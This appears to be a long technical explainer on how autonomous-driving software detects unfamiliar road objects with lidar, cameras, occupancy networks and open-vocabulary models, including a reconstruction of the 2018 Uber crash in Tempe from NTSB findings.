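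### Findings that hold across benchmarks

Good results on familiar classes don't guarantee good results on unfamiliar objects, with either lidar or cameras. In the lidar tests, adding a camera to Mask4Former3D raised its mean IoU on the familiar validation scenes from 35.0% to 48.4%, but lowered its AUROC for unfamiliar points whichever of the five scores was used. In WayPOP, Mask2Anomaly did best of the tested methods on familiar classes, but two others did better on the inserted objects.

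High average precision can also hide complete misses, as it did with Mask4Former3D in the lidar scans. The same thing happened on LostAndFound, where a method called LR had an average precision of 83.7% but a false positive rate of 100% at the threshold needed to catch 95% of the unfamiliar objects' pixels. LR uses a network that outlines only the objects it has been prompted to look for, so an object without a prompt gets no outline and a low score.

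The choice of score carries over less well from one network to another. On LostAndFound, Shoeb and colleagues got an average precision of 60.2% with the maximum logit and 36.9% with entropy, using the same camera network. In the lidar tests, however, entropy had the higher AUROC for four of the five networks. A developer therefore has to compare the scores on the network that will run in the car, using unfamiliar objects that were not used in training or in choosing the threshold.

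Camera tests strongly support outlier training, but DriveOSS leaves open whether it would help as much with lidar. An object pasted into a photograph looks reasonably realistic, but one inserted into a lidar scan also needs realistic reflections, gaps and shadows. Without these, the network may learn to recognise the editing instead of the object.

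## Finding objects without a trained class for them

Most of the anomaly scores in the previous section start from a network with a fixed list of classes. Software can also find objects without such a list. It can measure where solid surfaces are and how they move, which requires no class names, or it can use a model trained on images paired with text to look for anything that someone describes in words.

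### Grouping lidar points above the road

A few geometric steps are enough to find a ladder, a mattress or a cow in a good lidar scan. The software removes the points within a few centimetres of the road, using the height filter from the previous section. It then groups the remaining points that are closer together than a set limit, and draws a box round each group with enough points.

The limit is hard to choose because points spread out with distance. Beams 0.2 degrees apart are 7 cm apart at 20 metres and 17 cm apart at 50 metres. A limit of 10 cm would break a distant lorry into pieces, while one of 50 cm would merge a child with the van beside her. Increasing the limit with distance helps, but objects that touch will still merge.

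In *OpenAD*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) used grouping to draft three-dimensional boxes for a test set of unusual road objects. They used it only for objects with fairly complete point clouds and drew the other boxes by hand. They point out that lidar alone can't detect some hazards, such as cables or nails close to the road surface.

### A ball at 50 metres

Small objects may give the software very few points to group. The gap between neighbouring beams is:

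gap = distance × tan(angle between beams)

The table applies this to a ball 22 cm across, about the size of a football, and a lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart. The last column assumes that the points are equally spaced sideways and vertically, though on many lidars they are closer together sideways.

| Distance | Gap between beams | Rows that hit the ball, on average | Points on the ball, on average |
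|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 35 cm | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 50 m | 17 cm | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 20 m | 7 cm | 3.2 | 8 |
| 10 m | 3.5 cm | 6.3 | 31 |

At 50 metres one or two rows hit the ball, and at 20 metres usually three. About six rows would hit a child 1.1 metres tall at 50 metres. The road filter makes the ball harder to find. If it removes everything within 5 cm of the surface, it leaves only the top 17 cm of the ball, which is slightly less than the spacing between rows at 50 metres.

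If the software needs five points to form a group, it can detect the ball only within about 25 metres, even without the road filter. Under the earlier braking assumptions, a car needs about 18 metres to stop from 30 mph and 29 metres from 40 mph. With this lidar, the software would therefore detect the ball in time for a car to stop from 30 mph, but not from 40 mph.

Combining several scans would give more points on a stationary ball, once the software has corrected for the car's movement. But at ten scans a second, a ball rolling at 3 metres per second moves 30 cm between scans. That is more than its width, so the combined points form a trail instead of a ball.

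### Stereo and radar

Stereo vision measures distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, and the size of the shift, called the disparity, gives the distance:

distance = focal length in pixels × gap between cameras ÷ disparity

Suppose the focal length is 2,000 pixels and the cameras are 30 cm apart. An object at 20 metres has a disparity of 30 pixels, and one at 50 metres has a disparity of 12. If the software measures each disparity half a pixel too small, it overestimates the distance by about 0.3 metres for the nearer object and 2.2 metres for the farther one. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance.

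The same camera would show the ball at 50 metres as a disc about 9 pixels wide, covering about 60 pixels, while the lidar has one or two points. However, the software has to match those pixels correctly between the two images, which is difficult in the dark, on blank surfaces and on repeated patterns such as railings.

Radar can also detect an object without a trained class for it, but it measures speed only towards or away from the car, so a ball rolling straight across the road ahead shows almost no speed. Plastic balls and wooden ladders reflect radio waves weakly. A metal manhole cover can reflect them strongly and cause a false alarm. Designers can suppress these false alarms by ignoring stationary reflections, but the radar may then miss a stationary obstacle.

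### Marking space as filled or free

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into occupied and free parts without having to identify what occupies them. Many versions use voxels, which are small cubes in a three-dimensional grid. *InfraOcc* (2026), a benchmark for roadside cameras, labels each voxel occupied, free or unobserved. The unobserved label matters because there may be a child in the hidden space behind a parked van, and a network trained to label that space free would do so without evidence.

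*Visual Implicit Geometry Transformer for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a camera network that learns occupancy from lidar and works with individual points in space instead of voxels.

1. The car records images from several cameras and a lidar scan at the same time.
2. A laser pulse hits the ladder and returns. The training program draws a straight line from the lidar to the point of reflection.
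3. The program picks points along the line. It labels those in front of the ladder "free", since the pulse passed through them, and those in a thin layer at the ladder's surface "filled". It gives no label to the space behind.
4. The network estimates from the images how likely each chosen point is to be filled. Training adjusts the weights to bring these estimates closer to the labels.
5. After training, the network can estimate occupancy from camera images alone.

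This needs synchronised images and lidar scans, but no boxes or class names from annotators. *UnO* (2024) uses lidar pulses in a similar way and explains that the filled layer has to be thin because a thick one would distort narrow objects and could produce contradictory labels when pulses hit the same object from different directions. *UnO* also notes that hidden space and materials that don't reflect the laser get no labels.

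Other occupancy methods rely on annotators. *Occ3D* (2023) argues that people can't label voxels from images, because images lack accurate depth. Its software combines many annotated lidar scans to fill in the gaps, treating moving objects separately from the background. It then traces lines from the lidar and cameras to tell free space from hidden space, and uses the images to remove misplaced voxels. *Scene as Occupancy* (2023) used lidar scans and annotated boxes to label over 1.4 billion voxels in 34,149 frames of nuScenes, about 41,000 per frame.

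Those voxels have 16 classes, so part of the closed-set problem remains. *LOC* (2025) notes that most earlier occupancy work used fixed categories. If nobody drew a box round a rolling ball, the software would probably add it to the background, and combining frames would smear it into a low ridge across the road. In a grid of 40 cm cubes, a ball lying on the road may also share a voxel with the road surface, and because each voxel gets only one label, the ball may not be labelled.

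Some researchers have tried to make labels without human annotators or lidar. *ShelfOcc* (2025) makes them from camera images, using large pre-trained models that estimate three-dimensional shape. These models usually assume that nothing in the scene moves, so the software has to separate out the moving objects, combine the static background across frames and then put the moving objects back frame by frame. *Easy3D-Labels* (2025), which also trains on software-made labels, reports that methods without human labels have historically performed worse than methods with them. It leaves tests in rain, fog and low light to future work.

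Networks can learn motion without annotators too. *SelfOccFlow* (Timoneda, Herb and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to represent the static and moving parts of a scene separately. For each part, the network estimates the distance from any point to the nearest surface. It learns motion by combining frames over time and checking which image features match. A car with such a network could in principle report that something is moving left at 3 metres per second without a class for balls.

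### Steam, spray and plastic bags

Measuring shape also causes the opposite error, in which something harmless looks solid. Steam from a manhole and spray behind a lorry contain water droplets that reflect laser pulses, and a dense cloud can produce a group of points as large as a car. If the training data includes such scans, the labelling steps above mark the steam as filled, and the network learns to treat steam as solid.

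Software often combines readings over time to remove false alarms. A simple occupancy grid multiplies the odds that a voxel is filled by the odds from each new reading. If one reflection means a 70% chance that the voxel is filled, its odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.3 to 1. Starting from even odds, three such readings give 12.7 to 1, or a 93% probability. This calculation assumes that the readings are independent. Repeated reflections from steam rising from the same manhole are not, so they keep raising the calculated probability even though nothing solid is there.

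Radar helps here because its longer waves pass through droplets much better than laser light does. A camera may also show that a cloud is translucent or has no clear edge.

Lidar correctly detects the surface of a plastic bag, but measuring that surface more accurately won't show that a car can safely drive over the bag. Software can recognize a bag drifting in the wind by its motion, but a bag caught on the road looks much like a stone of the same size. The software therefore has to identify the object, or at least what it's made of.

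### Cameras alone or cameras with lidar

Tesla estimates shape from cameras alone, while Waymo also uses lidar and radar. Elon Musk has long argued that because people drive with their eyes, a good enough network should be able to drive using only images. Cameras are also cheap and show much more detail than lidar, and a car that uses only cameras doesn't have to resolve conflicts between different kinds of sensor.

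Lidar can help detect unfamiliar objects because it measures distance instead of inferring it. A network that estimates depth from a single image relies on cues learned from examples, such as the usual size of a car or the texture of asphalt. Those cues are likely to be weakest for an unfamiliar object. Lidar also supplies its own light, so it works at night.

The best direct comparison of detecting unfamiliar objects with and without lidar comes from Xia and colleagues' test set. It has 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets, with boxes around 13,164 common objects and 6,597 unusual ones, including cement blocks and tangled wires. *OpenAD* (2024), another version of their paper, tests a method both ways. A model called GenerateU draws boxes on the camera image and writes a name for each object. A small network then estimates each object's distance and converts the flat box into a three-dimensional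 one. The lidar version uses laser points to correct the distances.

| | Cameras only | Cameras and lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, all objects | 12.9% | 34.5% |
| Recall, unseen classes in nuScenes scenes | 3.6% | 11.2% |
| Recall, unseen classes in the other datasets | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Average position error | 1.34 m | 1.06 m |

"Unseen" means the class had no labels in the nuScenes training data. Lidar roughly tripled recall. With a different image model, the method's recall improved almost as much, from 13.9% to 36.1% over all objects.

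This is good evidence that measured distance helps, but it doesn't settle the argument between the companies. The converter was small and learned from only ten common classes in one dataset. Depth estimates from images are often less accurate when the cameras change, and most of the test scenes came from other cars. A company with far more video from its own cameras might close much of the gap. Results from fixed-class detectors in the same tests partly support this. BEVFormer v2, which uses cameras, had a recall of 33.1% over all objects, close to the 33.5% of BEVFusion, which also uses lidar, but its average position error was larger, at 1.06 metres against 0.73. Neither detector found more than 0.1% of the objects in unseen classes.

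Camera images can also improve lidar methods. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) adds images from eight cameras to LIDO, the lidar method from the previous section. For each occupied 25 cm square of ground, its network picks out relevant image features and uses them to adjust the lidar features. Each adjustment is limited to 10% of the original feature's size so that a bad image can't override the lidar data.

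On STU, the earlier lidar benchmark, the false positive rate at 95% detection fell from 34.9% to 10.6%, and average precision rose from 27.5% to 35.7%. Some of this improvement came from retraining the lidar network for these scans. Compared with the retrained network, adding images accounted for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained in average precision. The improved method would still flag about 10,500 ordinary points in an average scan to catch 42 unfamiliar ones.

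There seems to be no public test of a Tesla and a Waymo car on the same unfamiliar objects. Until there is one, the safer conclusion is that lidar makes unfamiliar objects easier to locate, and that a developer who leaves it out has to show that cameras can locate them as well, particularly at night.

### Matching an image to a written name

Models trained on images and text can recognise objects that no driving dataset labels. The best-known is CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes CLIP's two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that turns text into a list of the same length. Training makes the lists similar for a photograph and its own caption, and dissimilar for mismatched pairs.

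To name an object, the software compares the object's list of numbers with the lists for several written descriptions, called prompts. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities. The table gives invented similarities for a photograph of a ladder, which are multiplied by 100, a typical scale, before softmax.

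| Prompt | Similarity | Three classes only | Plus "an unexpected object" | Plus "a ladder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bicycle | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.001 |
| a person | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |
| a car | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| an unexpected object | 0.19 | – | 0.24 | – |
| a ladder | 0.27 | – | – | 0.999 |

If the prompt includes the word "ladder", the model identifies the ladder with near certainty, without any training on ladders. Without that word, it labels the ladder a bicycle, as a fixed-class detector might. Even if the network can recognize ladders, a correct answer depends on someone having thought to include the word.

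Yan and Elger use CLIP to check possible obstacles. Their software outlines the road, fills in the outline and looks for gaps that the segmentation network didn't recognise as road. CLIP then compares each gap with prompts for 19 familiar classes and, optionally, a few vague ones such as "an unexpected object on the road". If a familiar class gets a probability above 0.8, the software treats the gap as a familiar object. In the example above, this rule would dismiss the ladder as a bicycle when CLIP is given three prompts, but correctly flag it once the vague prompt is added. The method had the highest average precision of those compared on one version of LostAndFound. It also depends on the twentieth of its segmentation network's 100 region outputs, which happens to follow the road, so anyone who retrains the network has to find the right output again.

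A detector such as YOLO-World does this matching at many positions in the image and draws a box wherever the image matches a prompt. Researchers call such detectors "open-vocabulary" because users can change the prompts without retraining the model.

### How open-vocabulary detectors did on OpenAD

The camera-image part of OpenAD compares detectors that have a fixed class list, all trained on nuScenes, to models that learned from images and text. The table gives recall in percent.

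| Detector | Seen classes, nuScenes scenes | Unseen classes, nuScenes scenes | Unseen classes, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, fixed list | 27.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Co-DETR, fixed list | 45.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| YOLO-World v2, given prompts | 18.7 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| OWL-ViT v2, given prompts | 21.4 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| GenerateU, writes its own names | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| YOLO-World and Co-DETR combined | 46.7 | 10.1 | 7.2 |

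The zeros show that fixed-class detectors can't name new objects, which their design already guarantees, but they are weak evidence of how many such objects the detectors locate. A detection counts only if its name is close enough in meaning to the correct one, so a detector without the word "ladder" fails even if it draws a perfect box round the ladder but calls it a vehicle. A car that only needs to steer round the ladder could still use that box.

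The 10.2% is low for a model that can in principle detect anything. YOLO-World's prompts were the common classes from all five datasets plus "object that affects traffic" and "others". Since the test also requires a name close to the correct one, most of its successes were probably on objects that one of the other datasets listed.

The open models also detected irrelevant things, such as the sky, and drew several boxes on parts of the same object. Software combined YOLO-World with Co-DETR by aligning their confidence scores and removing boxes that overlapped and had similar names. The combination kept the strengths of both models. This is the most useful result in the table for a developer, because the car can gain some ability to recognise a cement block and still detect pedestrians well.

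### A prompt for everything else

Prompts like "others" work poorly because "others" is not a useful caption for any photograph on the internet. In *From Open Vocabulary to Open World*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2024) (not the researchers named Li in earlier sections) tried to compute a better prompt. They describe two ways open-vocabulary detectors fail: they give the wrong name to an object similar to a prompt, and they draw no box around an object unlike every prompt. Montoya and colleagues saw the same pattern in fixed-class detectors.

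For the distant objects, they use a method called Open World Embedding Learning. It starts with the list of numbers for the word "object" and subtracts part of the average for the known classes:

unknown = object − α × average direction of the known classes

The subtraction steers the search away from classes the detector already knows. Suppose each list has only two numbers. "Object" is (0.8, 0.6), the average direction of the known classes is (1, 0), a car is (0.98, 0.20) and a ladder is (0.30, 0.95). "Object" has a similarity of 0.90 to the car and 0.81 to the ladder, so it would mostly find cars again. With α at 0.4, the new prompt is (0.4, 0.6), which has a similarity of 0.71 to the car and 0.96 to the ladder.

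To catch objects that misleadingly resemble a known class, Li and colleagues train a separate check for each known class. Each check learns what typical members of its class look like at several sizes. If a fox matches the prompt "dog" but fails the check for dogs, the software relabels it "unknown".

They tested this on nuScenes, starting with vehicles as the only known classes.

| Method | Unknown objects found | Unknown objects given a known name |
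|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World with the prompt "object" | 2.1% | 12,316 |
| With the computed prompt | 24.5% | 18,241 |
| With the class checks | 28.8% | 1,653 |
| With both | 45.5% | 1,724 |

The computed prompt alone finds many more objects but also produces more wrong names, most of which the checks then remove. The improvement from 2.1% to 45.5% is large, but the classes left out as "unknown" at this stage were pedestrians and other ordinary road users from the nuScenes list, which appear constantly in city streets and in captioned photographs. The detector may not do as well on rarer objects, such as fallen ladders. The result also doesn't count false alarms on the background, which a car would have to deal with.

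### Combining road confidence with estimated depth

Software can avoid the problem of naming the obstacle by naming the road. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, use SAM 2, a large model that outlines whatever a user points to in an image. Their software gives it three points near the bottom of the picture, where the road should be, two points near the top that are not road, and a box round the bottom 70%. SAM 2 returns a road logit for every pixel, and the anomaly score is:

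score = 1 − sigmoid(road logit)

A pixel with a logit of 4 scores 0.02, and one with a logit of −4 scores 0.98. The software groups pixels that score above 0.5. It then removes groups smaller than 200 pixels, which are mostly noise, and large groups at the bottom edge of the image, which are usually the car's own bonnet.

Manhole covers and painted markings also score high, so a second model, Depth Anything V2, estimates depth from the same image. The software compares the median depth inside each group with the median in a ring of road around it. If the two are nearly equal, the software discards the group as flat.

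The prompts made a large difference. On SOS, a set of videos with obstacles on the road, average precision was 7% with one point, 19% with five points and 93% with the box as well. The depth check raised the F1 score from 23% to 34% on SOS, but only from 48.9% to 49.6% on LostAndFound. On the obstacle track from the previous section, the method flagged 3.8% of ordinary pixels at 95% detection, which is much better than maximum softmax but much worse than PixOOD. On the anomaly track, where objects can be anywhere in the scene, it flagged 69.7% because it only looks for objects on the road.

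A loose board or spilled load that lies flat can fail the depth check. Varghese and colleagues argue that flat objects are usually less dangerous, which is fair for cardboard but less so for a plank with nails. The software would also discard the 22 cm ball as noise beyond about 28 metres, where it covers fewer than the required 200 pixels with the camera from the stereo example.

Moving objects were harder to find. On a set of videos with dogs, rolling balls and skateboards, the F1 score was 15%, compared with 49% for RbA. The tracker links a group to one in the previous frame only if the two overlap, and a fast ball may not overlap its previous position.

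### Waymo's burning vehicle

Shape and motion can't reveal every danger. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with clear lanes beside it. An occupancy network would correctly mark those lanes as free, but a human driver would probably turn round.

Waymo says its vision-language model handles such cases. The model uses camera images, and Waymo trained it with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, then adapted it to driving data. In the example, it can signal that the scene is dangerous, which prompts the car to choose another route or turn round. A separate, faster component fuses the sensor readings, so the car can brake without waiting for the vision-language model.

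The example is plausible, but Waymo describes what the model can do without reporting how often it succeeds. Its account includes no miss rate for burning vehicles, no count of false warnings and no results for ladders or loose skateboards.

### Speed and invented answers

Large models are slow, and a car has limited computing power. A model that writes its answer one word at a time needs a separate calculation for each word. If an answer takes one second, a car at 30 mph travels 13 metres in that time. Waymo says its full-size models are too big to run in the car, so it distils them into smaller ones. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a paper on a driving model from the Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, says carmakers increasingly run the driving software and the dashboard on one computer, which leaves less computing power for each.

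Open-vocabulary detectors need less computation because the prompts stay the same from one image to the next, so the developer can convert them to numbers once and the car doesn't need the text network. *ReinSeg*, which uses no text, processes 21.8 scans a second, fast enough for a lidar that produces 10 or 20. A car's computer may not reach the speeds measured in a laboratory.

Models that produce text can also invent things, which researchers call hallucination. Sathyam and Li list this among the open problems for large models in driving, along with computing demands and failures on unfamiliar data. Xia and colleagues ran into this or a similar problem when they used models to name the objects in their test set. The best model they tried was right about 90% of the time overall but only about 65% on 30 difficult images. Open manholes and fallen wires were especially hard, so people had to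 check the labels.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* warns that a model trained only on questions and answers may describe a street fluently but be imprecise about where things are. When the researchers added a part for three-dimensional detection and trained only that part, it had limited success, which suggests that the original model's features didn't readily provide distances and shapes. Training the whole model on both tasks worked better. The resulting model outputs boxes and an occupancy map as well as text, so an engineer can compare what it writes with where it places things.

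Software in the car can similarly compare a model's detections with lidar or stereo measurements. If the model detects a ladder 20 metres ahead but lidar or stereo finds only flat road there, the detection is probably false. But a rule that rejected every detection without a measured surface would also reject a real cable lying on the asphalt.

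## Passing the label to tracking and prediction: the Tempe crash

A car can detect an object, measure its position correctly and still hit it if later software handles the label badly. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV struck her at 39 mph and killed her. The SUV belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was testing its own driving software with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

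The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstruct the software's behaviour from recorded data. The system reported no sensor faults. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never labelled her a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

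### How the label controlled the forecast

Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted the object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the software had already detected it) and a typical goal for its class. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane.

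When an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history. The software needed at least two positions to calculate a speed, so after each change it briefly had no speed for the object.

The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It assumed that the object would stay where it was, and treated it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

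The software didn't assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could predict that one would cross only from the person's observed speed, and only if it kept detecting them as a pedestrian. A single correct label in the middle of the sequence would therefore not have helped Herzberg much. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* makes the stronger claim that the software couldn't label anyone a pedestrian except near a crosswalk. One passage in the final report can be read that way, but the report's description of the rules contradicts that reading.

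### The last 5.6 seconds

The table follows the investigators' timeline. They give the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds, and the others are estimates from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | vehicle (radar) | none, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 99 m | other (lidar) | stays still |
| 4.2 | 80 m | vehicle | stays still |
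| 3.9 | 74 m | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | 48 m | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | other | stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 22 m | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 4 m | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

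KQED's summary begins with "unknown object" and leaves out the radar's detection. The section "What the classifier does with an object it has never seen" explains why a detector's label can alternate like this.

The road's lane widths give a rough idea of how fast Herzberg was walking. She was about 3 metres from the median kerb when the radar detected her, and the middle of the car's lane was about 12 metres from that kerb. She therefore covered about 9 metres in 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second, which is a brisk walk.

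At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had 0.3 seconds of history for the pedestrian under one label, during which she had moved about half a metre. At 2.5 seconds, it had 0.1 seconds of history, during which she had moved 16 centimetres. Direction is hard to infer from such short histories, and both times the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

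At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software again labelled her "other" and treated her as stationary at the edge of the car's lane. It planned to steer round her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

### How much room the car needed

Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared. From 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second, the stopping distance at that rate is:

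20.1² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed (engineers call this rate jerk). With this limit, the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, and the calculation has two parts:

distance while braking builds up = 20.1 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 ≈ 26 metres

speed at the end of the build-up = 20.1 − 5 × 1.4² ÷ 2 ≈ 15.2 metres per second

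distance from there to a stop = 15.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres

The total stopping distance is about 42 metres, which a car at 45 mph covers in 2.1 seconds. The software could therefore have waited about 3.5 seconds after first detecting Herzberg and still stopped the car before it reached her. Even 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that a bicycle would ride along the next lane, a correct prediction would have left just enough room to stop.

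### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required harder or more sudden braking than its limits allowed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. IEEE Spectrum reports that the software alerted the operator at the same time, but the NTSB found that no alert sounded when the suppression began.

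After the one-second delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact.

This design could hardly ever help with a real obstacle that stayed in the way. If the car already needs to brake harder than permitted to avoid the obstacle, it needs to brake even harder after driving towards it for another second. The software would brake hard only if the hazard had moved or the first calculation had been wrong.

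In Tempe, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second suppression began and about 4 metres away when it ended. The next table shows the estimated effect of braking as soon as suppression began.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| 7 m/s², built up at 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| 7 m/s², built up at 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
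| 9 m/s² at once | car stops about a metre short |

Removing only the one-second wait would have made little difference, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up kept it weak for most of the remaining distance. The last row uses the average braking of 0.92 g that Tempe police calculated for that car on that road. Real brakes need a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

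### The official finding

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records show that her account was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In a police test four days later, under the same street lighting, an officer driving the SUV could see from 637 feet away a colleague standing by the median with a bicycle.

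The finding also lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

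The NTSB did not include the software's label errors in the probable cause. It expects a system under development to make mistakes, and it criticized Uber for not managing a foreseeable risk. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber had trained them for this.

### What Uber changed

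Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| A label changes | software ignores earlier positions | software uses all earlier positions |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | no goal | crossing is a possible goal |
| Emergency | no braking for one second | no delay |
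| Collision that braking can't prevent | alert and gradual slowing | emergency braking |
| Limit on braking build-up | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | off | on |

Uber had switched off Volvo's system during automated driving because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on and varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed in the simulation that the sensors worked perfectly.

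Uber also reran the crash data through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself, and the new version contained other changes, so it isn't possible to tell from the result how much the retained history contributed. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph.

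The NTSB's list of changes includes no new rule for "other" objects, but keeping their earlier positions at least lets the software detect that they are moving.

### Keeping the motion when the label changes

The safest design stores an object's motion separately from its class. A Kalman filter needs only measured positions to estimate speed, so it can keep doing so however many times the label changes.

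The software could have forecast the Tempe collision 4.2 seconds ahead if it had kept an unbroken track of Herzberg and assumed she would keep walking at the same pace. By then she had walked about 2.3 metres since the first detection. At that speed, she would reach the middle of the car's lane in 4.2 seconds. The car was 80 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, so it would get there in 4.0 seconds. This forecast doesn't depend on whether she is classified as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else.

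Software can also lose an object's history even if no rule discards it. If the limits for matching detections to tracks depend on the object's class, as Autoware's do, a new label can make the match fail, and the software then starts a new track. Developers can check for this by replaying recorded drives with some labels changed at random and looking for jumps in the estimated speeds.

Smoothing the labels over time is a weaker remedy. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that in driving data from the company Lyft, the label changed for 2.1% of road users while the car observed them. Replacing each label with the most common one in a half-second window corrected only 1–3% of these changes, because most wrong labels lasted longer than that. In Tempe, the first "other" label lasted one second and the first "bicycle"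 label lasted 1.1 seconds.

### Unknown objects that move

Uber's rule treated unknown objects as stationary, which is a specific and often wrong prediction. If the software has measured an object's speed, it can predict that the object will continue at that speed, with a wide margin for turns and stops.

If the software hasn't yet estimated an object's speed, it can mark everywhere the object could reach. An object 2 metres from the car's path that might move at 2 metres per second could enter that path within a second, so the planner shouldn't treat the path as clear. "Choosing a response to an unfamiliar object" covers how strongly the car should react.

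### Carrying several classes forward

A detector usually calculates a probability for every class, but often passes on only the most likely class. Suppose it gives Herzberg 0.5 for vehicle, 0.4 for pedestrian and 0.1 for cyclist. If the prediction software receives only "vehicle", it forecasts a path along the lane and gives no weight to her crossing. With all three probabilities, it can give a crossing path a weight of about 0.4, which is enough reason for a planner to slow down.

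The software can also combine these probabilities along a track instead of starting again with each image. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) gives a formula for doing this with animals in video:

combined probability of a class = (previous × new) ÷ sum of (previous × new) over all classes

The table applies it to three invented images of a person pushing a bicycle.

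| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Vehicle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | vehicle |
| Image 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | cyclist |
| Image 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | vehicle |
| Combined | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.27 | pedestrian |

"Pedestrian" is not the top label in any of the three images, but it ranks first overall because it is the only class that scores reasonably well in all three. Software that kept only the top label from each image would have lost this evidence.

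The formula treats successive images as independent evidence, as the occupancy grid does with repeated reflections from steam. If the detector repeated the first image's scores 20 times, the combined probability of "vehicle" would reach about 99%. Developers can prevent this by giving each new image less weight. The formula can also make a wrong label for a ladder look increasingly certain.

Ivanovic and colleagues built a predictor, HAICU, that receives an object's position, speed and acceleration at each moment, together with the probability of every class. A network turns this history into a spread of possible paths. HAICU uses one simple motion model for all objects, because a model designed for cars would rule out movements that a pedestrian can make.

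They tested it on recordings from Tokyo with unsmoothed class probabilities from the perception software. The table gives the average distance between the most likely predicted position and the actual position 3 seconds ahead.

| Predictor | Error at 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Separate forecast for each class, weighted by probability | 1.64 m |
| Trajectron++, an earlier predictor that uses only the top class | 1.52 m |
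| HAICU, given only the top class | 1.41 m |
| HAICU, given all the probabilities | 1.35 m |

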